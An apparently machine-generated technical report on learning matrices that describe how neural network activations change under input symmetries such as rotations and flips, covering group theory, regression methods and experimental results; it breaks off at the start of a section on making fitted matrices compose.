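# Learning Symmetry Representations of Neural Network Activations

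## Groups, group representations and activations

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers for a given input. The *activation* of an input is this list at one chosen layer, treated as a vector of length $d$, where $d$ may be a few dozen in a small network and several thousand in a large one. Rotating a photograph by ninety degrees usually changes its activation. In some networks, multiplying the original activation by a certain $d \times d$ matrix gives approximately the new one, and the same matrix works whichever photograph is used. Few networks have such a matrix built in, so researchers learn it from pairs of activations, taken before and after the rotation. They want to know how a network stores the position or orientation of objects, and to separate that information from what the objects are.

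This subject draws on machine learning and algebra, which use the word "representation" differently. In machine learning it usually means the vector a network computes for an input, also called an activation, while in algebra it means a way of writing transformations as matrices. Laird, Bapat and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two senses in a footnote to *MatrixNet*, a paper on learning such matrices. This report uses "activation" for the first sense and "group representation" for the second, except in "linear representation hypothesis", an established name that uses the word in its machine-learning sense.

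### Groups, generators and relations

A *group* is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. Formally, it is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, where the result of a longer combination doesn't depend on how it is bracketed, one element $e$ changes nothing when combined with another, and every element has an inverse. Rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form the group C4. Adding reflections gives D4, which has eight elements. Order matters in D4, because flipping and then turning an image can give a different result from turning and then flipping it.

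Nobody needs to list every element. In C4 a single quarter turn $r$ yields all the others by repetition, so $r$ is a *group generator*. D4 needs two, $r$ and a flip $f$. A *relation* is an equation between products of generators, and three of them pin down D4:

$$r^4 = e, \qquad f^2 = e, \qquad frfr = e.$$

The last relation is equivalent to $frf = r^3$, which means that flipping the image, giving it a quarter turn and flipping it again has the same effect as three quarter turns. The same element can therefore be written in many ways. For example, $frf$, $r^3$ and $r^7$ are the same transformation.

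The *orbit* of an image is the set of all its transformed versions. A typical photograph has an orbit of four images under C4, while a blank square has an orbit of one. It often helps to choose one member of each orbit, such as the upright photograph, as the *canonical input* that represents the rest.

A *group representation* $\rho$ assigns to each transformation $g$ an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ so that matrix products match combined transformations:

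$$\rho(e) = I, \qquad \rho(gh) = \rho(g)\,\rho(h),$$

where $gh$ means "first $h$, then $g$". It follows that $\rho(g^{-1})$ is the inverse of $\rho(g)$, and that the matrices of the generators determine all the others. For D4 two 2 by 2 matrices suffice, a rotation by 90 degrees for $r$ and a reflection across the horizontal axis for $f$.

A group representation must preserve every equation that holds in the group, but it may assign the same matrix to different transformations. For example, assigning the identity matrix to every transformation satisfies the definition, as the textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* notes.

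### Four neurons and a quarter turn

Take a layer with four neurons, each tuned to an edge between a bright and a dark region. Neuron 1 responds when the bright side faces up, neuron 2 when it faces left, neuron 3 down and neuron 4 right. (The bright side matters: a plain line looks the same after a half turn, so it has only two distinct orientations under quarter turns.) Now turn the image a quarter turn counterclockwise. An edge that was bright on top becomes bright on the left, so neuron 2 now gives the response that neuron 1 gave before. The other responses move along in the same way, and neuron 4 hands its value to neuron 1. As a matrix:

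$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix}a_1\\a_2\\a_3\\a_4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}a_4\\a_1\\a_2\\a_3\end{pmatrix}.$$

An image with activation $(0.9,\ 0.2,\ 0,\ 0.1)$ has, once turned, the activation $(0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.2,\ 0)$. Applying $M$ again and again to $(a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4)$ gives

$$M^2: (a_3,a_4,a_1,a_2), \qquad M^3: (a_2,a_3,a_4,a_1), \qquad M^4: (a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4).$$

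So $M^4 = I$, as the relation $r^4 = e$ requires, and $I, M, M^2, M^3$ form a group representation of C4.

Matrices can also represent reflections. A left-right mirror image swaps neurons 2 and 4, so let $F$ be the matrix that swaps their activations. Applying $F$, then $M$, then $F$ to $(a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4)$ gives $(a_2,a_3,a_4,a_1)$, the same result as applying $M^3$. The matrices therefore satisfy the relation $frf = r^3$, and $M$ and $F$ together represent D4.

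The sum $a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4$ does not change under any of these transformations. It measures how much edge the image contains and ignores which way the edge faces. (Splitting $M$ fully into such separate parts is one of the main ways to read a learned matrix.)

### One linear map for every input

Write $\psi(x)$ for the activation of input $x$. The claim that the whole subject rests on is

$$\psi(gx) \approx \rho(g)\,\psi(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every } g \text{ in the group.}$$

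Activations that obey such a rule are *equivariant*, meaning that they change predictably. They are *invariant* if they do not change at all, which is the special case $\rho(g) = I$. A layer can combine the two. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) distinguishes networks that become equivariant by learning invariant features from those that learn sets of features that swap values, like the four neurons above.

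The claim is weaker than it seems if any map is allowed. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, pointed out that a suitable map exists whenever the activation determines the input. The map $\psi \circ g \circ \psi^{-1}$ recovers the image from its activation, transforms the image, and computes the new activation. Even a scrambled encoding has such a map, provided no two images share an activation. If two images do share one, a map can exist only if their transformed versions also share an activation.

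The substance therefore lies in two restrictions, that the map is linear and that it is the same for every input. Suppose neuron 2 reported the cube of its match with the image while the other three reported the match itself. A single rule would still carry old activations to new ones, but it would cube one entry and take the cube root of another, and no matrix can do that. Lenc and Vedaldi asked for a simple map partly because the next stage of a network is itself largely linear, so it can make direct use of a linear change. (They also allowed a constant vector added after the matrix. Appending a constant 1 to every activation turns that case back into a purely linear one.)

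The second restriction makes the claim testable. For any $d$ inputs with linearly independent activations, some matrix will fit perfectly whatever the network does, so only further inputs can test the claim.

If the claim held exactly, the matrices would have to multiply like the group. For any two transformations $g$ and $h$,

$$\rho(gh)\psi(x) = \psi(ghx) = \rho(g)\psi(hx) = \rho(g)\rho(h)\psi(x),$$

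so $\rho(gh)$ and $\rho(g)\rho(h)$ agree on every activation and on every sum of activations. In directions that no activation ever reaches, the data leave the matrices free. And since real networks satisfy the claim only approximately, matrices that someone fits one transformation at a time can drift away from the group's rules.

The approximation can be very good. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) learned a single matrix to predict how a 90-degree rotation of the input changes the activations of a small convolutional network that processed synthetic images of shapes. The matrix explained 99.3% of the variance in the activations for the rotated images, compared with 17.6% for the *identity baseline*, which predicts no change. For a large pretrained vision transformer, the matrix explained 98.1% and the baseline 95.0%. The transformer's activations were nearly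 invariant to the rotation, so the learned matrix contributed much less to the high score.

### Continuous groups and the matrix exponential

An image can also turn by 10 degrees, or by a hundredth of a degree. The rotations of the plane form a continuous group, with the 2 by 2 group representation

$$R(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R(\theta)R(\theta') = R(\theta+\theta').$$

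There are infinitely many of these matrices, but a single one generates them all. The tool is the *matrix exponential*, which applies the usual power series to a square matrix:

$$\exp(A) = I + A + \frac{A^2}{2!} + \frac{A^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

The matrix $L = \begin{pmatrix} 0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ satisfies $L^2 = -I$, so the even powers in the series for $\exp(\theta L)$ sum to $\cos\theta\, I$ and the odd powers sum to $\sin\theta\, L$. Adding them gives $\exp(\theta L) = R(\theta)$. The matrix $L$ is called the *infinitesimal generator* of the rotations because $R(\theta) \approx I + \theta L$ for small $\theta$. The infinitesimal generators of a continuous group make up its *Lie algebra*.

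The matrix exponential is attractive for learning because $\exp(A)$ is always invertible, with inverse $\exp(-A)$, and $\exp(0) = I$. A program can therefore adjust the entries of $A$ freely without producing a non-invertible matrix, and Laird and colleagues build their method on this.

Some invertible real matrices are not the exponential of any real matrix. The determinant of $\exp(A)$ is $e^{\operatorname{tr} A}$ (with $\operatorname{tr} A$ the sum of the diagonal entries), which is always positive when $A$ is real. A reflection of the plane has determinant $-1$, so it is not the exponential of any real matrix of the same size. The same is true of $M$ in the four-neuron example, since a cyclic shift of four items also has determinant $-1$. No family $\exp(tL)$ of real 4 by 4 matrices therefore passes through $M$, even if the image turns smoothly. With eight neurons at 45-degree spacing,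 the quarter turn shifts two separate cycles of four, so the determinant is $(-1)(-1) = 1$, and a real $L$ exists.

### Features as directions

Interpretability researchers seldom read activations one neuron at a time. Much of their work starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace in its current form to a 2022 paper by Elhage and others: networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property of the input that one might want to detect or change, such as the presence of a wheel. The hypothesis makes each activation a weighted sum,

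$$\psi(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\, D_i,$$

in which $D_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and the coefficient $z_i(x)$ is its strength in input $x$. Most coefficients are zero for any one input, which lets a layer hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions are only nearly perpendicular.

The directions need not line up with neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that no operation in a transformer's residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its result) singles out the neuron axes, so features may point in any direction. A matrix learned there will rarely look like the permutation $M$.

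The hypothesis does not appear to hold for all features. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that it holds for some features is hard to refute, so they propose tying each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs. Their best example is a network trained on the board game Othello. A linear readout of whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but a readout of whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. The claim about $\rho(g)$ should be equally specific, since it too may hold at one layer and fail at the next.

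The circle of weekdays is less of a problem for symmetry analysis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) counts a feature that occupies a plane as linear, because an invertible matrix maps planes to planes just as it maps lines to lines. This convention seems more useful here because a rotation within a plane moves every direction in it, so a feature that rotates with the input needs the whole plane.

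Erdogan and Lucic extend the hypothesis to groups by combining it with the central claim:

$$\psi(gx) = \rho(g)\sum_i z_i(x)\, D_i = \sum_i z_i(x)\,\bigl(\rho(g) D_i\bigr).$$

Transforming the input changes the directions but not the coefficients. For example, rotating an image of a wheel changes the direction in which the layer represents the wheel, while the wheel's coefficient stays the same. Here $x$ must be the canonical input of its orbit, because if every input in the orbit had the same coefficients and the same original directions $D_i$, the formula would make the activation invariant.

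The algebra follows in one line from linearity, so it cannot show by itself that this is the right way to describe a network. In the four-neuron example, two descriptions reproduce every activation exactly. The first has a single feature, "edge", whose direction moves from neuron 1 to neuron 2 as the image turns. The second has four features with fixed directions, and turning the image switches one off and the next one on. Erdogan and Lucic favor the first because the second needs a separate direction for each feature in each orientation.

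Feature directions and linear probes transform differently. A feature direction $D$ becomes $\rho(g)D$. A linear probe is a vector $w$ that measures a property of an activation through the product $w^\top\psi(x)$. To give the same value on the turned image, it must become $\rho(g)^{-\top}w$, which uses the inverse transpose. Yao and colleagues observe that researchers routinely confuse the two kinds of vector because both are lists of $d$ numbers. The two formulas are the same for rotations and permutations, but they may differ for a matrix learned without constraints.

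### Symmetries of the data and symmetries of the weights

Matrices also act on activations when we change coordinates. Yao and colleagues describe changes of coordinates that multiply every direction by a matrix $A$ and leave every coefficient fixed. The formula looks just like the one above, but the input stays the same, whereas rotating an image changes the input.

Such changes come from the weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define a symmetry of the parameters as a transformation of the weights $\theta$ that does not change the network's function: $f(g\cdot\theta, x) = f(\theta, x)$ for every input $x$. The standard example is renumbering the neurons of a layer and moving their incoming and outgoing weights to match. If four neurons respond to wheels, faces, printed text and trees, renumbering them cyclically multiplies the activation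 of every image by $M$. The fourth power of $M$ is still the identity, but this is unrelated to rotation or to the images.

The difference is clearest side by side, with the weights written in:

$$\underbrace{\psi(gx;\theta) \approx \rho(g)\,\psi(x;\theta)}_{\text{new input, same weights}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\psi(x;\theta') = A\,\psi(x;\theta)}_{\text{same input, new weights}}$$

The left-hand equation can fail for a given network, so it has to be tested empirically. The right-hand equation follows from the architecture, and the matrices $A$ it allows depend on the layer. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that for layers using ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, $A$ must be a permutation combined with positive rescaling of individual neurons. They checked this on a small image classifier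 by transforming the weights of one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Permitted matrices reduced accuracy far less than random orthogonal ones.

The two cases also differ in how they affect the network's output. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) contrasts rotating the activations alone, which in general changes the output, with rotating them while the next layer's weights undo the rotation, which does not. A data symmetry acts on the activations alone. If the learned matrix is right, feeding $\rho(g)\psi(x)$ into the unchanged remainder of the network should give an output close to the one for the transformed image.

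The two kinds of symmetry do interact. Suppose a change of weights turns each activation $\psi(x)$ into $\psi'(x) = A\psi(x)$. Then

$$\psi'(gx) = A\psi(gx) \approx A\rho(g)\psi(x) = A\rho(g)A^{-1}\,\psi'(x),$$

so the same network function, written with other weights, has the transformation matrix $A\rho(g)A^{-1}$. For the quarter turn its fourth power is still the identity, and its eigenvalues are those of the original. Its individual entries can be quite different, which limits what anyone may claim from them.

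## Collecting paired activations and fitting one matrix

To learn the matrix for one transformation, a researcher runs a network on a set of inputs and on their transformed copies, records the activations at one layer both times, and solves a regression problem. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this method in 2014, and later work has changed it little. The regression takes only a few lines of code, but the choices that come before it need more thought because they determine what a good fit means.

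### Choosing a transformation

Flips and quarter turns don't damage an image because they only rearrange its pixels. A rotation by 10 degrees damages it slightly, because interpolating between pixels blurs the image and the rotation cuts off its corners. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured this damage without a network by comparing the raw pixels of handwritten digits with those of their rotated copies. Their similarity score showed no discrepancy at quarter turns and a discrepancy of about 0.0001, on a scale from 0 to 1, at other angles. But the score was a poor detector of such damage, since a direct measure of equivariance error at the same angles was a hundred to a thousand times larger. Lenc and Vedaldi avoided the missing corners by predicting only the central part of each rotated image from a larger area of the original.

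The transformation must also be reversible for the matrix to belong to a group representation. *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff, 2026) fits matrices to quarter turns and flips, but also to grayscale conversion and to edits such as switching on a car's headlights. Grayscale conversion can't be undone, because it can turn pictures of a red car and a green car into the same picture. The regression still returns a matrix for it, and that matrix may fit well.

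### Reading before or after the nonlinearity

Lenc and Vedaldi read the activations of a convolutional network right after each bank of linear filters and before the ReLU. They found the matrices harder to learn from activations read after the ReLU, and attributed this to the ReLU never outputting a negative number.

Suppose a neuron responds positively to an edge that is bright on the left and negatively to one that is bright on the right. Mirroring the image multiplies its response by $-1$, which a matrix can do. After the ReLU, however, two images with responses $-3$ and $-5$ both give 0, while their mirror images give 3 and 5, so no function of this neuron's output alone can predict both. The layer keeps the information only if some other neuron responds to the two edges with the opposite signs.

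In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) compared the two reading points on small networks. They trained the networks on photographs, with a penalty that encouraged the output to respect left-right mirroring. They then fitted each matrix by least squares to 100,000 noise images and measured the relative error on 100,000 new ones. In a network trained to reproduce its input, the median error right after the first nonlinearity was 0.029 with Tanh, which preserves sign changes. With GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, the error was 0.40 at that point but 0.11 after the next linear layer.

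GELU satisfies $\sigma(t) - \sigma(-t) = t$, so two neurons with opposite weights can carry a signed number through the nonlinearity, and the next linear layer recovers it by subtracting their outputs. A fit that fails right after a nonlinearity may therefore still succeed at the next linear output, which is worth testing before drawing conclusions about the network.

The same paper gives a reason to expect such matrices even in networks not designed to have them. Shahverdi and colleagues proved that if a network's output is exactly equivariant, then some choice of weights computes the same function and makes every layer equivariant too. The theorem assumes that the network's function determines its weights up to symmetries such as renumbering neurons. Mathematicians have proved this for Tanh networks but only partly for deep ReLU networks. The theorem also does not cover skip connections,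 which most current networks have.

### One vector per image or one per position

A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions, each with a list of channel values. Treating the whole grid as one activation quickly becomes impractical. The first stage that Krey and colleagues read from SwinV2, an image transformer, has 48 by 48 positions and 256 channels. That is 589,824 numbers per image, and a full matrix would have 348 billion entries. Averaging over the positions leaves only 256 numbers but discards where features are in the image. The usual compromise is to treat the channel values at each position as a separate activation and apply the same small matrix at every position.

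Rotations need an extra step, because they also move the content. After a quarter turn counterclockwise, a wheel in the top left corner is in the bottom left corner, so comparing the two vectors at the top left compares the wheel with something else. Krey and colleagues therefore moved every vector to its new position first and fitted a matrix $W$ to the remaining change:

$$\psi(gx)_{g(p)} \approx W\,\psi(x)_p \quad \text{for every position } p.$$

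Over the whole grid, this is still a single large matrix, with one copy of $W$ for each position and zeros elsewhere. The identity baseline needs the same reordering. Otherwise, some of the improvement over the baseline comes from moving the vectors rather than from $W$. For left-right mirroring, Krey and colleagues found that moving the vectors alone produced a good mirrored image, so $W$ could add almost nothing.

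### The regression

Let $X$ be the $d \times n$ matrix whose columns are the activations $\psi(x_1),\dots,\psi(x_n)$ of the originals, and $Y$ the matrix with the activations $\psi(gx_i)$ of the transformed copies in the same order. Least squares chooses the matrix $A$ that minimizes

$$\|Y - AX\|_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^n \|\psi(gx_i) - A\psi(x_i)\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $A$ to zero gives $AXX^\top = YX^\top$. If the activations span all $d$ dimensions, $XX^\top$ is invertible and

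$$A = YX^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}.$$

Each row of $A$ is a separate regression that predicts one entry of the new activation from all entries of the old one.

Many studies also add a constant vector $b$, so the prediction is $A\psi(x) + b$. For any $A$, the best $b$ is $\bar y - A\bar x$, where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the mean activations of the originals and the copies. Fitting $A$ and $b$ together therefore gives the same $A$ as subtracting each mean first and then fitting $A$ alone. If the data contain the full orbit of every input, the copies are the same images in another order, and the two means are equal.

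*Ridge regression* adds a penalty $\lambda\|A\|_F^2$ on large entries, which changes the solution to

$$A = YX^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The inverse now always exists, but the penalty pulls $A$ toward zero. In directions that no activation reaches, $A$ is exactly zero, so it isn't invertible and can't be part of a group representation. Penalizing $\|A - I\|_F^2$ instead avoids this. The solution is then $A = I + (Y-X)X^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}$, which leaves those directions unchanged.

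A stricter option is to require $A$ to be orthogonal, so that it preserves lengths and angles. This is the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*, and it also has a closed form. If $YX^\top$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, with $U$ and $V$ orthogonal and $\Sigma$ diagonal, then the best orthogonal matrix is $UV^\top$. Centering matters more here, because an orthogonal matrix can't map one mean to another of a different length.

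Sparse variants limit the number of non-zero entries in each row. They work well for layers where a transformation mostly swaps neurons, as in the four-neuron example, where every row of $M$ has a single 1. They work less well for a transformer's residual stream, where features may not correspond to individual neurons.

### When an exact matrix exists

A matrix with $A\psi(x_i) = \psi(gx_i)$ for every input in a data set exists exactly when every linear dependence among the original activations also holds among the transformed ones:

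$$\sum_i c_i\,\psi(x_i) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_i c_i\,\psi(gx_i) = 0.$$

If $A$ exists, applying it to the left-hand sum gives the right-hand one, which proves one direction. For the other, we choose a largest possible set of linearly independent activations from the data and define $A$ to send each of them to its transformed version. (What $A$ does outside their span is arbitrary.) Every other activation in the data is a linear combination of the chosen ones. By assumption, the same linear relation holds after the transformation, so $A$ sends that activation to its transformed version too. If a constant vector $b$ is allowed, only linear dependences whose coefficients sum to zero must still hold after the transformation.

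The condition can fail even when the network is perfectly equivariant. Suppose a layer computes two quantities $v_1$ and $v_2$ that rotate into each other as the image turns, and also outputs their squares, so that the activation is $(v_1, v_2, v_1^2, v_2^2)$. Take four inputs with $(v_1,v_2)$ equal to $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The first two activations add up to $(0,0,2,2)$, and so do the last two. After a rotation of the quantities by 45 degrees, the first pair adds up to $(0,0,0,4)$ and the second to $(0,0,4,0)$. A matrix would have to send equal sums to equal sums, so no matrix exists, even though each activation still determines the activation after the rotation. A matrix does exist for a quarter turn, because the two squares swap. Adding a fifth neuron that computes $v_1v_2$ would make a matrix possible for the 45-degree turn.

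Schlesinger and colleagues built a larger example of this. They passed all 65,536 possible 4 by 4 black-and-white images through a filter that is exactly equivariant to quarter turns, then a readout that included squares of mixtures of the filter's outputs. The activations before and after a turn determined each other completely, yet the best linear map with a constant left a residual near 0.7, compared with 1.0 for randomly shuffled pairs. They note that real networks compute many squared quantities, so a poor fit may only mean that the change is predictable but nonlinear.

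### How many inputs it takes

If the activations of $n$ inputs span $r$ dimensions, there are $n - r$ independent linear dependences among them, and the network can fail the condition at any of these. If $n = r$, there are none, so a matrix always exists. A perfect fit to $d$ linearly independent activations therefore proves nothing about the network. In that case $X^\top X$ is invertible, and $A = Y(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ satisfies $AX = Y$ for any $Y$, even one whose columns are random numbers or the activations of unrelated images. If the fit also includes a constant vector, even $d + 1$ inputs can fit perfectly.

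Held-out inputs are still needed when $n > d$, because least squares explains about $d/n$ of the variance in the training targets even if they are pure noise. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $n = 8{,}192$ pairs, a matrix fitted to noise would have a training $R^2$ of about 0.5.

A standard result gives a sense of how many pairs are enough. Assume that the activations follow a Gaussian distribution and that the part of each target entry no matrix can predict is independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error per entry on a new input is then

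$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right).$$

This is about twice the unavoidable error when $n = 2d$ and about 11% above it when $n = 10d$. Shahverdi and colleagues used 100,000 samples for the 64 neurons in the first layer, so their $n$ was far above $10d$.

Reading one vector per position multiplies the number of pairs, but neighboring positions have similar vectors, so the added pairs provide less information than the same number of independent pairs. All positions of an image, and all members of its orbit, should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the held-out set contains near copies of the training data.

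### The original experiments

Lenc and Vedaldi began with HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), a hand-designed way of describing images. It divides an image into cells and, for each cell, records the strength of the edges in each direction. Mirroring an image or rotating it by 180 degrees only rearranges the entries of its HOG description, so the correct matrix is known.

They fitted matrices with about a million entries to 1,000 images and tested them on 1,000 others. Plain least squares overfitted badly. Ridge regression did much better, and forward selection, which builds up each row one entry at a time, did better still. Forward selection allowed five non-zero entries per row, or 0.2% of the matrix, which implies rows of about 2,500 entries. Each row therefore had more unknowns than there were training images, so plain least squares could reproduce the training data whatever the targets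 were. For the half turn, forward selection reached zero error, while the other two methods failed to find the permutation.

A second restriction used the layout of the image. The content of a cell in the rotated image comes from a known place in the original, so the matrix needs entries only for cells near that place. For a 45-degree rotation, the best setting was a 3 by 3 neighborhood with five entries per row. With smaller neighborhoods, even least squares did about as well as the other methods. The restriction also cut the fitting time for a 9 by 9 grid from 281 seconds to 13.

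They then turned to AlexNet, the 2012 convolutional network that started the wave of deep learning in image recognition. They used a convolutional map, which first moves each position to where the transformation sends it, rounding to the nearest grid point, and then applies the same small filters everywhere. Rotations and flips act the same way across the whole image, so the change in the channels should also be the same everywhere. Krey and colleagues later used this scheme with filters that cover a single position.

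The second change was the loss. Write $\psi$ for the network up to the chosen layer and $h$ for everything after it. The network receives a transformed image $g^{-1}x_i$, the map tries to undo the transformation in the activation, and $h$ classifies the result. Apart from a penalty on the size of $A$, the map minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\bigl(y_i,\; h(A\,\psi(g^{-1}x_i) + b)\bigr),$$

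where $y_i$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the loss that trained the network in the first place. Nothing in this formula asks the output of the map to equal $\psi(x_i)$.

The table gives the top-1 error on ImageNet photographs, which is the share of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong. The error was 0.43 on untransformed images.

| Transformation | No map | Conv1 | Conv2 | Conv3 | Conv4 | Conv5 |
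|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Quarter turn | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Shrinking by a factor of 1.4 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A learned map at the first layer corrects nearly all the error caused by a vertical flip or a quarter turn. The correction becomes less complete with depth, and Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper layers are too specialized to transform well in ways absent from the training images. A horizontal flip causes little error even without a map. The paper says the same of shrinking, but the map reduces that error from 0.61 to between 0.45 and 0.50, which contradicts the claim.

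The paper compares this loss with sparse regression on the activations themselves, using the vertical flip. At the first two layers, regression needed fewer images and gave a similar classification error. From the third layer on, the map trained through the rest of the network gave much lower classification error, even though regression reconstructed the activations more accurately. Squared error weights every direction equally, but later layers depend on some directions far more than others, so a small error in those directions can hurt classification.

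This result supports checking a matrix through the rest of the network, but a matrix trained that way on the correct labels may raise accuracy without reproducing the activation of the untransformed image. Its success shows that a linear map can recover the surviving information. This is weaker evidence that $\psi(gx) \approx \rho(g)\psi(x)$, and powers of such a matrix need not predict anything.

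Lenc and Vedaldi also used the maps to count invariant channels. They scored each channel by how well it predicted itself after the transformation. They then replaced the map's rows for the highest-scoring channels with rows of the identity matrix, as many as they could without making classification more than 5% worse. At the fifth layer, 255 of 256 channels counted as invariant to horizontal flips, but only 47 to vertical flips and 56 to quarter turns. AlexNet had evidently learned the invariance needed for photographs of everyday objects.

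### One matrix per transformation in current networks

Krey and colleagues ran the closest recent repetition, on photographs of cars, birds and bedrooms. They used three pretrained networks, the convolutional network ConvNeXt and the transformers SwinV2 and DINOv3. DINOv3, unlike the other two, learned without labels. For each transformation, they trained one shared matrix and, for comparison, several nonlinear maps, up to a four-layer transformer that took all positions as input at once. To judge the results, they compared predicted activations with true ones on held-out images and turned the predictions back into pictures with a separate diffusion model.

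For ConvNeXt and SwinV2, the single matrix often did almost as well as the much larger nonlinear maps, especially at the deepest stage. Results for DINOv3 were less consistent, with a marked drop at its middle stage. The matrix did worst on transformations that cover part of the image with a colored square or add an object at a particular place. This is expected because the matrix is applied to each position separately, with no direct information about where that position is in the image.

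They also tried simpler and more constrained fits. Adding the same vector to every activation failed for several transformations. Ridge regression in closed form matched the matrix trained by gradient descent. Orthogonal matrices worked on some images and failed completely on others with the same transformation. A separate matrix for each position reproduced the edits but gave worse pictures, in which neighboring regions didn't line up. The constant vector $b$ made almost no difference.

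Krey and colleagues also compared the predicted change in activations with the true change, because a high overall score can hide a poorly predicted change. At ConvNeXt's last stage, the average cosine similarity between the two was roughly 0.82 to 0.87 for transformations of the whole image, such as rotations, but much lower for masks and removed objects. The matrix also tended to underestimate large changes. When they passed the predicted activations to a car classifier, its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the edited images. They claim only that a linear map is enough for prediction in these settings, and leave open whether the activations have a linear structure.

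Erdogan and Lucic's results suggest more caution about large networks. Their matrices had a harder task, because powers of a single matrix had to predict all the quarter turns. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the identity baseline's unexplained variance that the learned matrix explains.

| Network | Images | $R^2$, learned matrix | $R^2$, identity baseline | Share of the remainder explained |
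|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Small fully connected network | Shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer | Shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| ZooBot | Galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| DinoBloom | Blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

In the three large pretrained networks, the learned matrices leave between a third and two thirds of the change caused by a rotation unexplained, although all five matrices look good by the usual score. Some of the unexplained change may be nonlinear, and some may come from using the same matrix for every rotation.

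For language models, a translated text is the nearest equivalent of a rotated image. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) centers the activations of parallel texts separately for each language and fits an orthogonal matrix that maps the other language's activations to the English ones. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) fits an unconstrained least-squares matrix in the same direction for each layer, as one way of steering a model. Both use the matrix to improve performance in other languages. Translation is a looser transformation than flipping an image, because a sentence has many correct translations and translating it back rarely returns the exact original.

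*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted maps between two separate models, one trained on English and one on French. An orthogonal matrix matched 88.7% of English sentences to the right French counterpart, compared with 0.2% for the identity. Separately trained networks share no coordinates, so the identity's low score doesn't imply a large change. More flexible maps had similar squared errors but retrieved fewer correct sentences, so here too reconstruction error was a poor measure of a map's usefulness.

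Another transformation is adding a question to a text. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sentence's activation, computed without the question, linearly predicts how the model would answer a question about the sentence. For a question about the sentence's tense, the predicted answer probabilities nearly matched the real ones in Llama-3.1-8B, with a divergence of 0.02 (zero is a perfect match). In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the divergence was 0.23. They fitted only one vector and one constant for each possible answer, which is a narrower result than fitting a full matrix that predicts the new activation.

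The evidence for the original finding is thus strongest for flips and quarter turns in vision networks trained with labels. It concerns one transformation at a time, and a matrix that predicts a single step well may fail when applied repeatedly. Krey and colleagues fitted a matrix to a 10-degree hue shift and applied it 36 times, which should return every color to its starting point, although the regression did not require $A^{36} = I$. Every sequence they tried eventually broke down, which they attribute to hues missing from the training data and to errors that built up with each step.

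## Making the matrices multiply like the group

The hue experiment failed on a task for which the matrix had not been fitted. In a group representation, the matrix for a half turn is the square of the matrix for a quarter turn, and four quarter turns give the identity. Matrices with this property also take less work to learn, because the matrices for the group's generators determine the rest. *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015) made early use of this property. Its network was trained so that each of a few camera motions acts on the activations through a matrix. Multiplying two of these matrices gave the matrix for a combined motion that was not among the training motions.

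### Why separate fits don't compose

Lenc and Vedaldi fitted a matrix for each transformation separately. Least squares gives the best matrix for each one, but multiplying the matrices for two transformations generally doesn't give the matrix for their composition, even with unlimited data.

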